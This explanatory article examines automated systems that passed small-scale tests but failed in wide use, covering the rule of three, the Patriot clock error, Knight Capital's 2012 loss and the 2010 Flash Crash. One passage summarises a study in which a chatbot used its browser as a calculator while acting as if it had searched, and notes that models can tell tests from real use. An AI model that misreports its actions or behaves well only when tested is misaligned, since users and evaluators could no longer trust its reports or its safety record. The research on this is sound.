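# Accidents from automated systems that worked on a small scale and failed in wide use

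## Why good results on a small scale do not show safety on a large one

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person deciding each step. Its makers usually see it work first in a limited setting, such as a test, a pilot, a small group of users or calm conditions. Wide deployment comes later, when many more people or machines use the system, or use it for longer, in more places, or with more money or authority. Some systems do well in the limited setting and then cause unintended harm in wide deployment. Such accidents have hit stock exchanges, crypto markets, hospitals, a company that bought houses by algorithm, millions of computers that received a faulty software update, robotaxi fleets and, in 2025 and 2026, businesses that let AI models run commands on their machines. Attackers played a part in a few cases, but only where wide use had drawn them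 to an existing fault.

### How use widens

Wide use involves several changes, which cause harm in different ways. Running more copies of a system gives a rare failure more chances to occur and puts the same defect in many places at once. Running a system for longer lets small errors accumulate. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe an early example from the 1970s and 1980s involving adaptive controllers, which control a machine and adjust their own settings as they run. Such a controller could run steadily for a long time and then suddenly begin to oscillate. Steady operation gave it too little information to adjust its settings correctly, so they drifted. Designers could not foresee this because it happened only when the controller was running the real machine.

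New places, new users or a new season can take a system outside its operating conditions, the circumstances its makers designed and tested it for. When a model has learned its task from data, this problem is usually called distribution shift, meaning that the data it receives in use differ from the data its makers built or tested it on. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, imagine a phone app that detects skin cancer very accurately in field tests, mostly on northern Europeans. In their scenario, millions of Americans download the app, and it misses cancers on dark skin for years before anyone looks at the statistics.

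When an automated system handles more money, each error costs more. In a market, larger sums also change the conditions, since an order for a million shares moves the price in a way that an order for a hundred does not. Giving a system more authority removes the person who would have caught its mistakes. An AI agent, for example, is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or placing orders. In a trial, it may propose a wrong command and do no harm because a person checks it first. If the agent has permission to act on a live system, with real users and real data, the same command runs and deletes something.

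When automated systems interact more with one another, they produce effects that none of them shows when it runs alone. In crypto lending, for example, a smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves money by its own rules) lends against collateral. It gets the collateral's price from a price feed, called an oracle. If the price drops too far, the contract forcibly closes the borrower's position and sells the collateral, which is known as liquidation. The sale pushes the price down, the feed passes the lower price to every other lending contract, and some of those start selling too. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its own later input or that of similar systems. It is also an example of tight coupling, in which parts are linked so directly and react so quickly that trouble spreads before anyone can step in.

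Any of these changes can expose a latent fault, a defect that does no harm until some condition brings it into play.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and suppose the uses are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester with n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a record would be a one-in-twenty fluke. That means solving

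(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so n × p is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) presented this "rule of three" to surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. Eypasch calculated the bound for published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the records were compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. Drug makers apply the same rule to side effects that no trial patient had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

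The gap in scale between trial and use is usually far larger for automated systems than for surgery. After a thousand trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The actual number may be far smaller, but even a much lower rate can be serious. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of getting through a thousand trials without a failure, and will then fail about 100 times in a million uses.

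The rule also shows how much testing a strong claim would need. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. On American roads, 1.09 people were dying per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

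Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object that the rule ignores what the tester already knows, and that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions if someone later treats it as an estimate. They would rather be "candid than conservative". Their objection is fair, since an engineer who knows why a system works has more to go on than a count of runs without failure. But prior knowledge helps only as far as it is right about the new conditions, which are often what the designers misjudged.

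A small test can also reveal more than a pass or a fail. Safety tests use hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how probable a bad answer was for each query, even when the model gave a good one. They then extrapolated from the riskiest queries in the test. With 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful for a hundredfold increase in scale, though not very precise.

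Everything so far assumes, as Jones and colleagues openly state, that later uses resemble the trials. Suppose a delivery robot never fails on dry ground but fails once in 50 trips in rain. A thousand dry trials give a bound of 3,000 failures per million trips, but if a fifth of later trips are in rain, the real figure is 4,000. More dry trials make the bound more misleading. After 100,000 of them, it falls to 30 per million, while the real figure is still 4,000.

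How much a safety record counts in new conditions depends on what is known about how they differ from the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has a clean record from the winter and is about to drive the same city in summer. In the example, an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Even so, under cautious assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 clean summer ones, and further winter evidence soon stops helping. This car is moving from the harder season to the easier one. A company moving its cars from a sunny city to a snowy one could not start by assuming that the new conditions are probably no more dangerous.

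Small differences between testing and real use can make a test's predictions badly wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had a new chatbot model answer real conversations from an earlier model's users to predict how often it would misbehave after release. This is about as close to real use as a test can come, and most of the predictions were decent. The worst was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2 after release. The users' conversations had changed little, and most of the error came from technical differences between the test environment and the live one.

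The same study found that another copy of a model could identify ordinary test tasks as tests at least 98.9% of the time, while it mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its clean record comes from conditions that are rare in wide deployment. Even realistic tests can be too few to reveal rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

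### One at a time or all together

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, but failures among copies of one program often are not. For example, two fleets could each have 800 machines that each fail one day in 1,000. The machines in fleet A fail independently of each other, while those in fleet B all fail on the same day. Fleet B shows correlated failure, in which many copies or users of a system fail together because they share a cause.

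| | Fleet A, independent | Fleet B, correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Days with no failure | about 45 in 100 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Typical worst day in 1,000 | about 5 machines | 800 machines |

A repair crew that can fix ten machines a day will almost never fall behind in fleet A. In fleet B, it will have nothing to do for years, and then 800 machines will fail in one morning and take eighty days to repair. If the machines are vehicles, they will also block the streets until they are dealt with. Nobody could tell the fleets apart by watching a single machine, however long they watched, and fleet B looks better most of the time because none of its machines are failing.

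Correlation also reduces the number of independent trials. Suppose 800 machines run for 100 days without a failure. If the machines are independent, that is 80,000 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/80,000 per machine per day. For a fault that hits every machine at once, it is only 100 trials, and the bound is 3/100 per day. The record is therefore compatible with the whole fleet stopping about once a month.

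Arnold and Toner give a fictional example of how such a fault arises. A taxi company teaches its driverless cars to brake for human faces, and its engineers show that it works by stepping in front of the cars on a test track. The company sends the update to every car. Then several cities cover their buses with advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour, and cars across the country brake for Springsteen's printed face, causing thousands of collisions. Real robotaxi fleets have since stopped all at once, but for other reasons.

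### The clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot missile battery was there to stop it but never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report Congress requested from its audit agency, the General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a rounding error.

The Army had designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. A battery would stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions, ran for days, and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

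After the Patriot's radar first detects a missile, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last sighting to calculate where to look next. It marks off an area of sky called the range gate and ignores everything outside it. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the converted time fell short by about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, according to GAO's figures. The error grew the longer the system ran without a restart.

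| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a Patriot battery had run for about 20 hours, the target lay outside the range gate, the area of sky where the radar searched for it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its radar was searching the wrong part of the sky.

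This was a latent fault, and no amount of testing under the original conditions would have exposed it. A thousand four-hour runs without a failure would add up to 4,000 hours of operation, but none of them would last long enough to trigger the fault. From these runs, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3%, yet a battery that had run for 100 hours was practically certain to fail to track a Scud.

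People found the fault in time to prevent the failure. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. American commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared an unexpected shutdown, but Israeli commanders attached them. On February 11 the Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama and showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses its target at 50%, so by simple proportion the limit is 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not make that calculation, and assumed that other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more. They released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. Turning the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software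 reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the Scud struck.

### Perrow, Leveson and the aircraft carriers

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known general account of such disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified technologies by whether their interactions are linear or complex and whether their coupling is loose or tight. In a complex system, separate small failures can combine in ways that nobody expected. Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, whatever precautions its operators take.

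According to this argument, tightly coupled systems need central command, because a small mishap grows quickly and everyone must coordinate their response. If the system is also complex, it needs local judgement, because only people close to the trouble can work out what is happening, and an organisation cannot fully have both. Extra safety devices do not reliably solve the problem, since they add parts that can interact. Princeton University Press' *Normal Accidents* page gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

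The main objection is that some organisations run such systems with very few accidents. Researchers on "high reliability organisations" studied, among others, the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and its submarines. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists what they found: deference to expertise regardless of rank, a habit of learning from failures, and authority that moves between the centre and the front line as needed. If crews can do that, Perrow's dilemma can be overcome, though with difficulty. A defender can reply that "sooner or later" sets no date, but this weakens the claim, because an accident that is inevitable only over a thousand years doesn't matter to someone running a ship for forty.

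Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects how both sides frame the dispute and treats safety as a matter of control. In her view, every hazardous system must stay within certain limits, and an accident happens when the people, rules and devices around it fail to keep it there. This can happen without any part breaking. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A reliable part can meet its specification every time and still cause deaths if the specification does not fit the circumstances. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) add in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the lessons drawn from high reliability organisations are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

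*Machine Failing* argues that the Dhahran accident fits neither of the older theories. It was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, because specialists understood the cause and had a remedy. That seems right. The article also argues that a better culture in the Army could not have prevented the accident, which it attributes to the distance between the soldiers and the contractors who wrote the software. GAO's account makes this harder to accept. An organisation that habitually learned from small failures would have used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit and put it in the warning.

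Leveson's account fits the Patriot failure best. The Patriot had a limit of about 20 hours between restarts, and nothing in the software, the manuals or the chain of command enforced it. But the theory fits almost too easily, since after any accident one can name a limit that somebody should have enforced. Perrow at least identifies in advance which systems to worry about.

The two views also lead to different practical advice. A follower of Perrow would loosen the coupling between a system's parts or give up the worst technologies altogether. A follower of Leveson would look for the limits of safe operation and build something to enforce them. In software, this is often a staged release, in which a new version goes to a few users or machines first and spreads only if nothing goes wrong. It may also be a circuit breaker, which pauses activity automatically when a set limit is crossed, or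 a kill switch, which stops a system at once, by hand or automatically. Patriot crews could switch their batteries off, but they had no figure for when to do so.

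## How an incomplete software update cost Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes

In late July 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest stock trading firms in the United States, released new software in stages, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. On August 1, the first day the new software was used, that server began trading shares continuously. Knight took 45 minutes to halt the orders and lost more than $460 million on the trades.

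Knight executed orders for brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E*Trade, mostly on behalf of private investors. Six weeks before the accident, its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told a committee of Congress that the firm typically made about 4 million trades a day and called its data centers "some of the largest and most reliable in the industry" (*Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*, 2012).

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock trading, investigated the accident. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

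### The fault in the order router

Knight sent many of its orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS, which accounted for about 1% of all trading in listed American shares. If a customer wanted 500 shares and no single exchange had that many on offer, SMARS would split the customer's order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders, perhaps for 200 shares on one exchange and 300 on another. SMARS needed a running count of the shares bought so that it would stop at 500.

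Power Peg, an old function of SMARS, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where an order with the right setting could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if an order started it, but the defect caused no harm for seven years.

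Then the New York Stock Exchange announced the Retail Liquidity Program, a one-year trial for orders from private investors that would open on August 1, 2012. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. To mark the orders that should use this code, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once started Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg from every server, which would have made reusing the flag safe. Starting on July 27, it installed the new code on a few servers each day, but the eighth server never received it, so Power Peg remained there. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work on SMARS, and nobody noticed that the server had been missed.

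The accident required all four of the failures: the old code left in place, the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server. Perrow's theory of accidents is about such combinations of small failures, but this one was not especially hard to prevent. The SEC concluded that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter, and that "a simple double-check" in 2012 could have revealed the missed server. *SEC Addresses Market Technology After Knight Debacle* (Flanagan, 2012) reported that the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, blamed "basic technology 101 issues" at a meeting that October. She added that competition to bring out new products quickly may leave less time for careful testing.

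### The morning of August 1

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. Some customers had sent orders for the new programme that were meant for early trading, and one of Knight's internal systems began sending e-mails about them. The e-mails referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, the system had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight employees. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

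When trading began, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. In the example above, the server would buy the customer's 500 shares and then keep buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

Power Peg processed 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes, it turned them into more than 4 million executions (completed trades), covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 trades per order and nearly 1,500 a second. Knight had made as many trades as it normally did in a full day. It now held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and had not arranged to borrow.

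In 75 of the affected stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%. Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). Other investors trading these stocks got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying or selling.

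The exchange cancelled some trades in only six stocks. For Wizzard, it cancelled those at $4.68 or more, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012), so a purchase at $4.60, nearly a third above the previous close, would have stood. Knight asked the SEC to let it out of more trades, but the SEC refused. "This was an error, by any definition this was an error," Joyce complained, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2012). But cancelling the trades would have passed some of the cost of Knight's mistake to the people on the other side, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

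Much of the loss seems to have come from Knight's effect on prices. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, explains that Knight's buying pushed shares up, and that it then had to sell them for less than it had paid. The first estimate, $440 million, was more than the firm's revenue for the previous quarter. The final figure was $461.1 million, according to Wagner. Knight's shares fell by 32% on the day of the accident and by 63% on the next. The firm survived because a group of financial firms put in $400 million for stock convertible into about 73% of the company, according to the filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). The following July, Knight merged with Getco, one of its rescuers.

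### Why no control stopped the orders

Most of Knight's checks for mistaken orders took place before the orders reached SMARS. The firm did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault almost immediately. One control kept the price of child orders within 9.5% of the best market price at the time the parent order arrived. But it did not apply to the 212 orders, because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

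Trades that Knight could not match to a customer's order went into a holding account, the 33 Account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

Senior staff saw positions building up in the 33 Account as soon as the market opened. They were using PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, which showed positions only after the trades had happened. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new ones had come from.

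One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, but SMARS had nothing similar. In September 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago listed measures that could have reduced the loss. According to Flanagan, these were limits on how many orders a firm can send in a given time, limits on positions and losses, and a kill switch. After a crash in 2010, regulators had introduced circuit breakers for single stocks, but pausing one stock does not stop a faulty router from trading the others.

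### Why undoing the update made things worse

Knight had no procedure for an emergency like this, and SMARS went on trading while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Rolling back a bad update is common practice, but here it spread the fault. Those servers also contained Power Peg, and without the new code, incoming orders with the flag set started it there too.

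The old version had run safely until July only because no order called for Power Peg. By August 1, a new kind of order did, so going back to the old version by removing the update did not make the system safe. Knight would also have had to stop those orders or disconnect SMARS from the market. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

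### Why the staged release gave no warning

Knight installed the new code on its servers over several days, whereas the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 went out to millions of computers at once. In the filing that Mondo Visione quotes, Knight described an "installation that day", but the several-day timeline comes from the SEC's later and fuller investigation.

In a staged release, a few machines do real work while people watch for trouble. Knight installed its software in stages from July 27 to July 31, but the exchange's programme had not yet opened, so no orders carried the flag that would activate either the new code or Power Peg. The servers could have processed any number of ordinary orders without showing a sign of the fault. When the programme opened, flagged orders could reach all eight servers on the same morning.

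Even a trial with flagged orders could have missed the eighth server. If SMARS had assigned orders to servers at random, a single test order would have had a seven-in-eight chance of missing the faulty server, and Knight would have needed 23 test orders for a 95% chance of reaching it. Knight could have covered all eight servers with eight orders by sending one to each. A test order for a few shares would also have limited the damage, provided that somebody was watching and could cut the connection.

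### What the market access rule already required

In November 2010, well before the accident, the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for an average of 300 shares at $20, and goes unnoticed for two minutes. In that time, less than a twentieth of how long Knight's accident lasted, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

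The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls that reject orders that would take the firm over a preset financial limit, that have an unreasonable price or size, or "that indicate duplicative orders". The SEC explained that the financial controls must act automatically, before an order reaches the market. They must also count the orders a firm sends, not just the trades it completes, because losses can build up quickly. Some firms had objected that duplicates are hard to recognise and that the controls might block genuine orders. The SEC kept the requirement but let each firm choose its own settings, within reason.

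Firms had to comply with parts of the rule from July 2011 and with the rest by the end of November. Knight concluded that it complied, but its first review mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Joyce's March 2012 certificate said only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting mistake.

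In 2013 Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. In the SEC (2013) press release, Daniel Hawke, who led the unit that investigated, said firms must ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* noted that some of the findings, such as those on retesting unused code and checking new installations, resembled a separate regulation that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted. A firm reading the rule in 2011 might therefore not have realised that it covered such practices. But its text did require a firm-wide limit and a check for duplicates, and either control could have stopped the orders early if it had worked at the point where orders left SMARS.

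Knight had also received a warning. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data to practise disaster recovery. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks kept using the test data by mistake, and its system quoted prices to the market based on it. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. The SEC found that Knight's response was too narrow because it only prevented the same problem from recurring. Knight had not considered whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Ten months later one of them did, and none of the fixes applied to it.

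## How trading programs drove one another in the Flash Crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour as many firms' trading programs each followed their own rules. The fall temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016). The Flash Crash involved no defect comparable to the faulty order router that caused Knight's losses two years later.

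The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. Their staffs issued the official report jointly on September 30, 2010, and the CFTC lists it with two companion reports on its page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's main findings and then examine the trading in individual accounts.

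The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, which is an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use the E-mini to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day.

### A selling program that looked only at volume

Share prices had been falling all day, partly because of bad news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on the shares it owned. The joint report did not name the company. No trader had changed its position in the contract by so much in one day that year.

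The company left the selling to a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This rule is reasonable in a calm market, because heavy trading usually means there are many buyers. But trading volume also rises when programs resell the same contract to one another. A contract passed along by five programs adds five trades to the volume, even if no one who wants to keep it has bought it.

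Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program starts by selling 900. Let *m* be the number of times each of these contracts changes hands within the minute, including the first sale. Then:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + *m* × this minute's sales)

| Minute | Contracts sold if *m* = 1 | If *m* = 5 | If *m* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
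| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 8,959 |
| 8 | 989 | 1,634 | 25,798 |

If every contract goes straight to someone who keeps it, the program settles at 989 contracts a minute and needs about 76 minutes to sell 75,000. If each contract changes hands five times, it needs about 47 minutes. If each changes hands more than about 11 times (1 divided by 0.09), every contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one in the next minute, and the selling keeps accelerating. At 15 times, the program finishes in the eighth minute. The number of other investors is the same in all three cases, so the program sells faster without any sign that more people want to buy.

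Trading programs reacted to one another in a feedback loop during the crash. According to the joint report, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, passed the same positions back and forth. In the 14 seconds just before the market reached its low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

Waddell & Reed had sold this many contracts in a single day once in the previous twelve months. For that sale, according to the joint report, it combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On May 6, the same number sold in about twenty minutes. The earlier sale had gone well, but it used a different method in a calmer market, so it was poor evidence that the May 6 sale would also go well.

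### From futures to single shares

At first, high-frequency traders, arbitrageurs, and investors who wanted to hold the contracts bought the E-minis being sold. The arbitrageurs sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, at the same time, to profit from gaps between the futures and stock prices. Their trades spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market.

The steepest part of the fall began at about 2:42. The high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further. In three and a half minutes the E-mini lost nearly 5%. By 2:45:28, the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

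A circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop orders are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level, and the breaker halts trading if a cascade of them would move the price by more than six index points. During the halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades happen until an auction sets a new price. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 2:55 it was back to where it had been before the steepest fall.

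The selling program kept running and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts while the price was rising, more than twice as fast as it had sold during the fall. Buyers had returned, so the rule that had helped to push the price down did no visible harm this time.

Individual shares were still falling. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop automatically after unusually large price moves so that staff could check the data. These pauses protected each firm, but when many firms paused at once, most offers to buy disappeared. Meanwhile, falling prices set off stop orders from private investors, which added to the selling.

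Some of these orders were matched with quotes that nobody had meant to trade on. Exchanges required certain dealers, called market makers, to quote prices at all times. A market maker who did not want to trade could comply with a "stub quote", such as an offer to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000. Stub quotes were harmless as long as anyone else was offering a better price. The SEC (2010) effectively banned them that November.

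Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple traded at almost $100,000 at one point. According to Mary Schapiro's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2010), Procter & Gamble fell by about 36% and 3M by 18%.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the close. Procter & Gamble's price had fallen by well under 60%, so people who sold at its lowest point had to accept the loss. The Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points at its worst and closed down 348.

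### What the fastest traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including the buyer's and seller's accounts. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading behavior. To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days, keep its holdings within a narrow range during the day, and have an end-of-day position that averaged no more than 5% of its daily trading. They called the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". On an average day, 189 Market Makers traded.

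Kirilenko and colleagues labelled these accounts by their behaviour on May 3 to 5 and kept the same labels for May 6, so an account that changed its behaviour in the crash stayed in its group and the change would show up in the results. They classified the other accounts day by day. They called an account a fundamental buyer or seller if its net purchases or sales for the day were at least 15% of its trading. These accounts probably belonged to institutions investing for the longer term.

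For each second, the study compared the change in a group's holdings with the change in price over that second and the 20 before it. The relationship between the two changed for the Market Makers during the crash, but it did not change significantly for the High Frequency Traders while prices fell.

The High Frequency Traders may still have contributed to the crash, because from second to second they tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. On the three calmer days, they made 34% of all purchases that took up an existing offer to sell, but 58% of such purchases among the last 100 contracts before the price went up. Just after the rise, their share was 15%. Kirilenko and colleagues think this fits a strategy of trading against offers that slower traders have not yet updated. Selling into a small dip usually does little harm because someone else soon buys, but few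 others were buying on May 6.

The intermediaries also limited how much they would hold. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days, while the selling program had 75,000 to sell.

The study covers only completed trades in one contract, so it leaves out withdrawn orders and everything that happened in individual shares. The fall lasted 808 seconds, which may be too short to detect a real change in traders' behaviour. The comparison also does not show whether the traders moved the price or reacted to it.

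### The dispute over the cause

The joint report attributes the crash to an unsettled market and one very large, very fast sale. CME Group (2010), the owner of the Chicago exchange, objected the day after the report came out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded on May 6, and less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The seller had a legitimate reason to sell, entered its orders in small amounts, and sold more than half of the contracts while the market was rising. Waddell & Reed had said in May that it was one of more than 250 firms trading the E-mini at the time.

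These figures are probably right, but they understate the effect of the sale. The program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so its share shrank whenever trading sped up. If volume doubles in a minute, 9% of the old volume is 4.5% of the new. Volume also includes the contracts that fast traders were passing to each other. The program's sales are better compared with the gap between long-term sellers' sales and long-term buyers' purchases. Kirilenko and colleagues put that gap at 33,944 contracts during the fall, and the program sold about 35,000 in the same period. If everyone else had behaved the same way without the program, the two sides would have been close to balanced.

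According to *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, a big enough sale can move prices considerably even if the seller keeps to 5% or 10% of a day's volume, and selling quickly probably deepens the temporary part of the price drop. In 2010, prices fell somewhat more than the paper's formula predicts for a sale of that size, and the speed of the sale may explain the difference.

Accounts differ even on how the program sold. The market data firm Nanex argued that it never took up existing offers to buy and only waited for buyers to come to it. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from Waddell & Reed, found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best available price. In their paper *The Flash Crash*, they suggest that arbitrage between the markets broke down, leaving the seller with only the buyers in Chicago. This would help explain why the fall became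 so steep, but they call their evidence suggestive.

In April 2015, five years after the crash, the US government named another cause. British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. Prosecutors and the CFTC accused him of "spoofing", which means placing large orders to make other traders think many people want to sell, then cancelling the orders before they can trade. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, put the alleged profits at $40 million. In 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, neither of which requires proof that the orders caused a crash.

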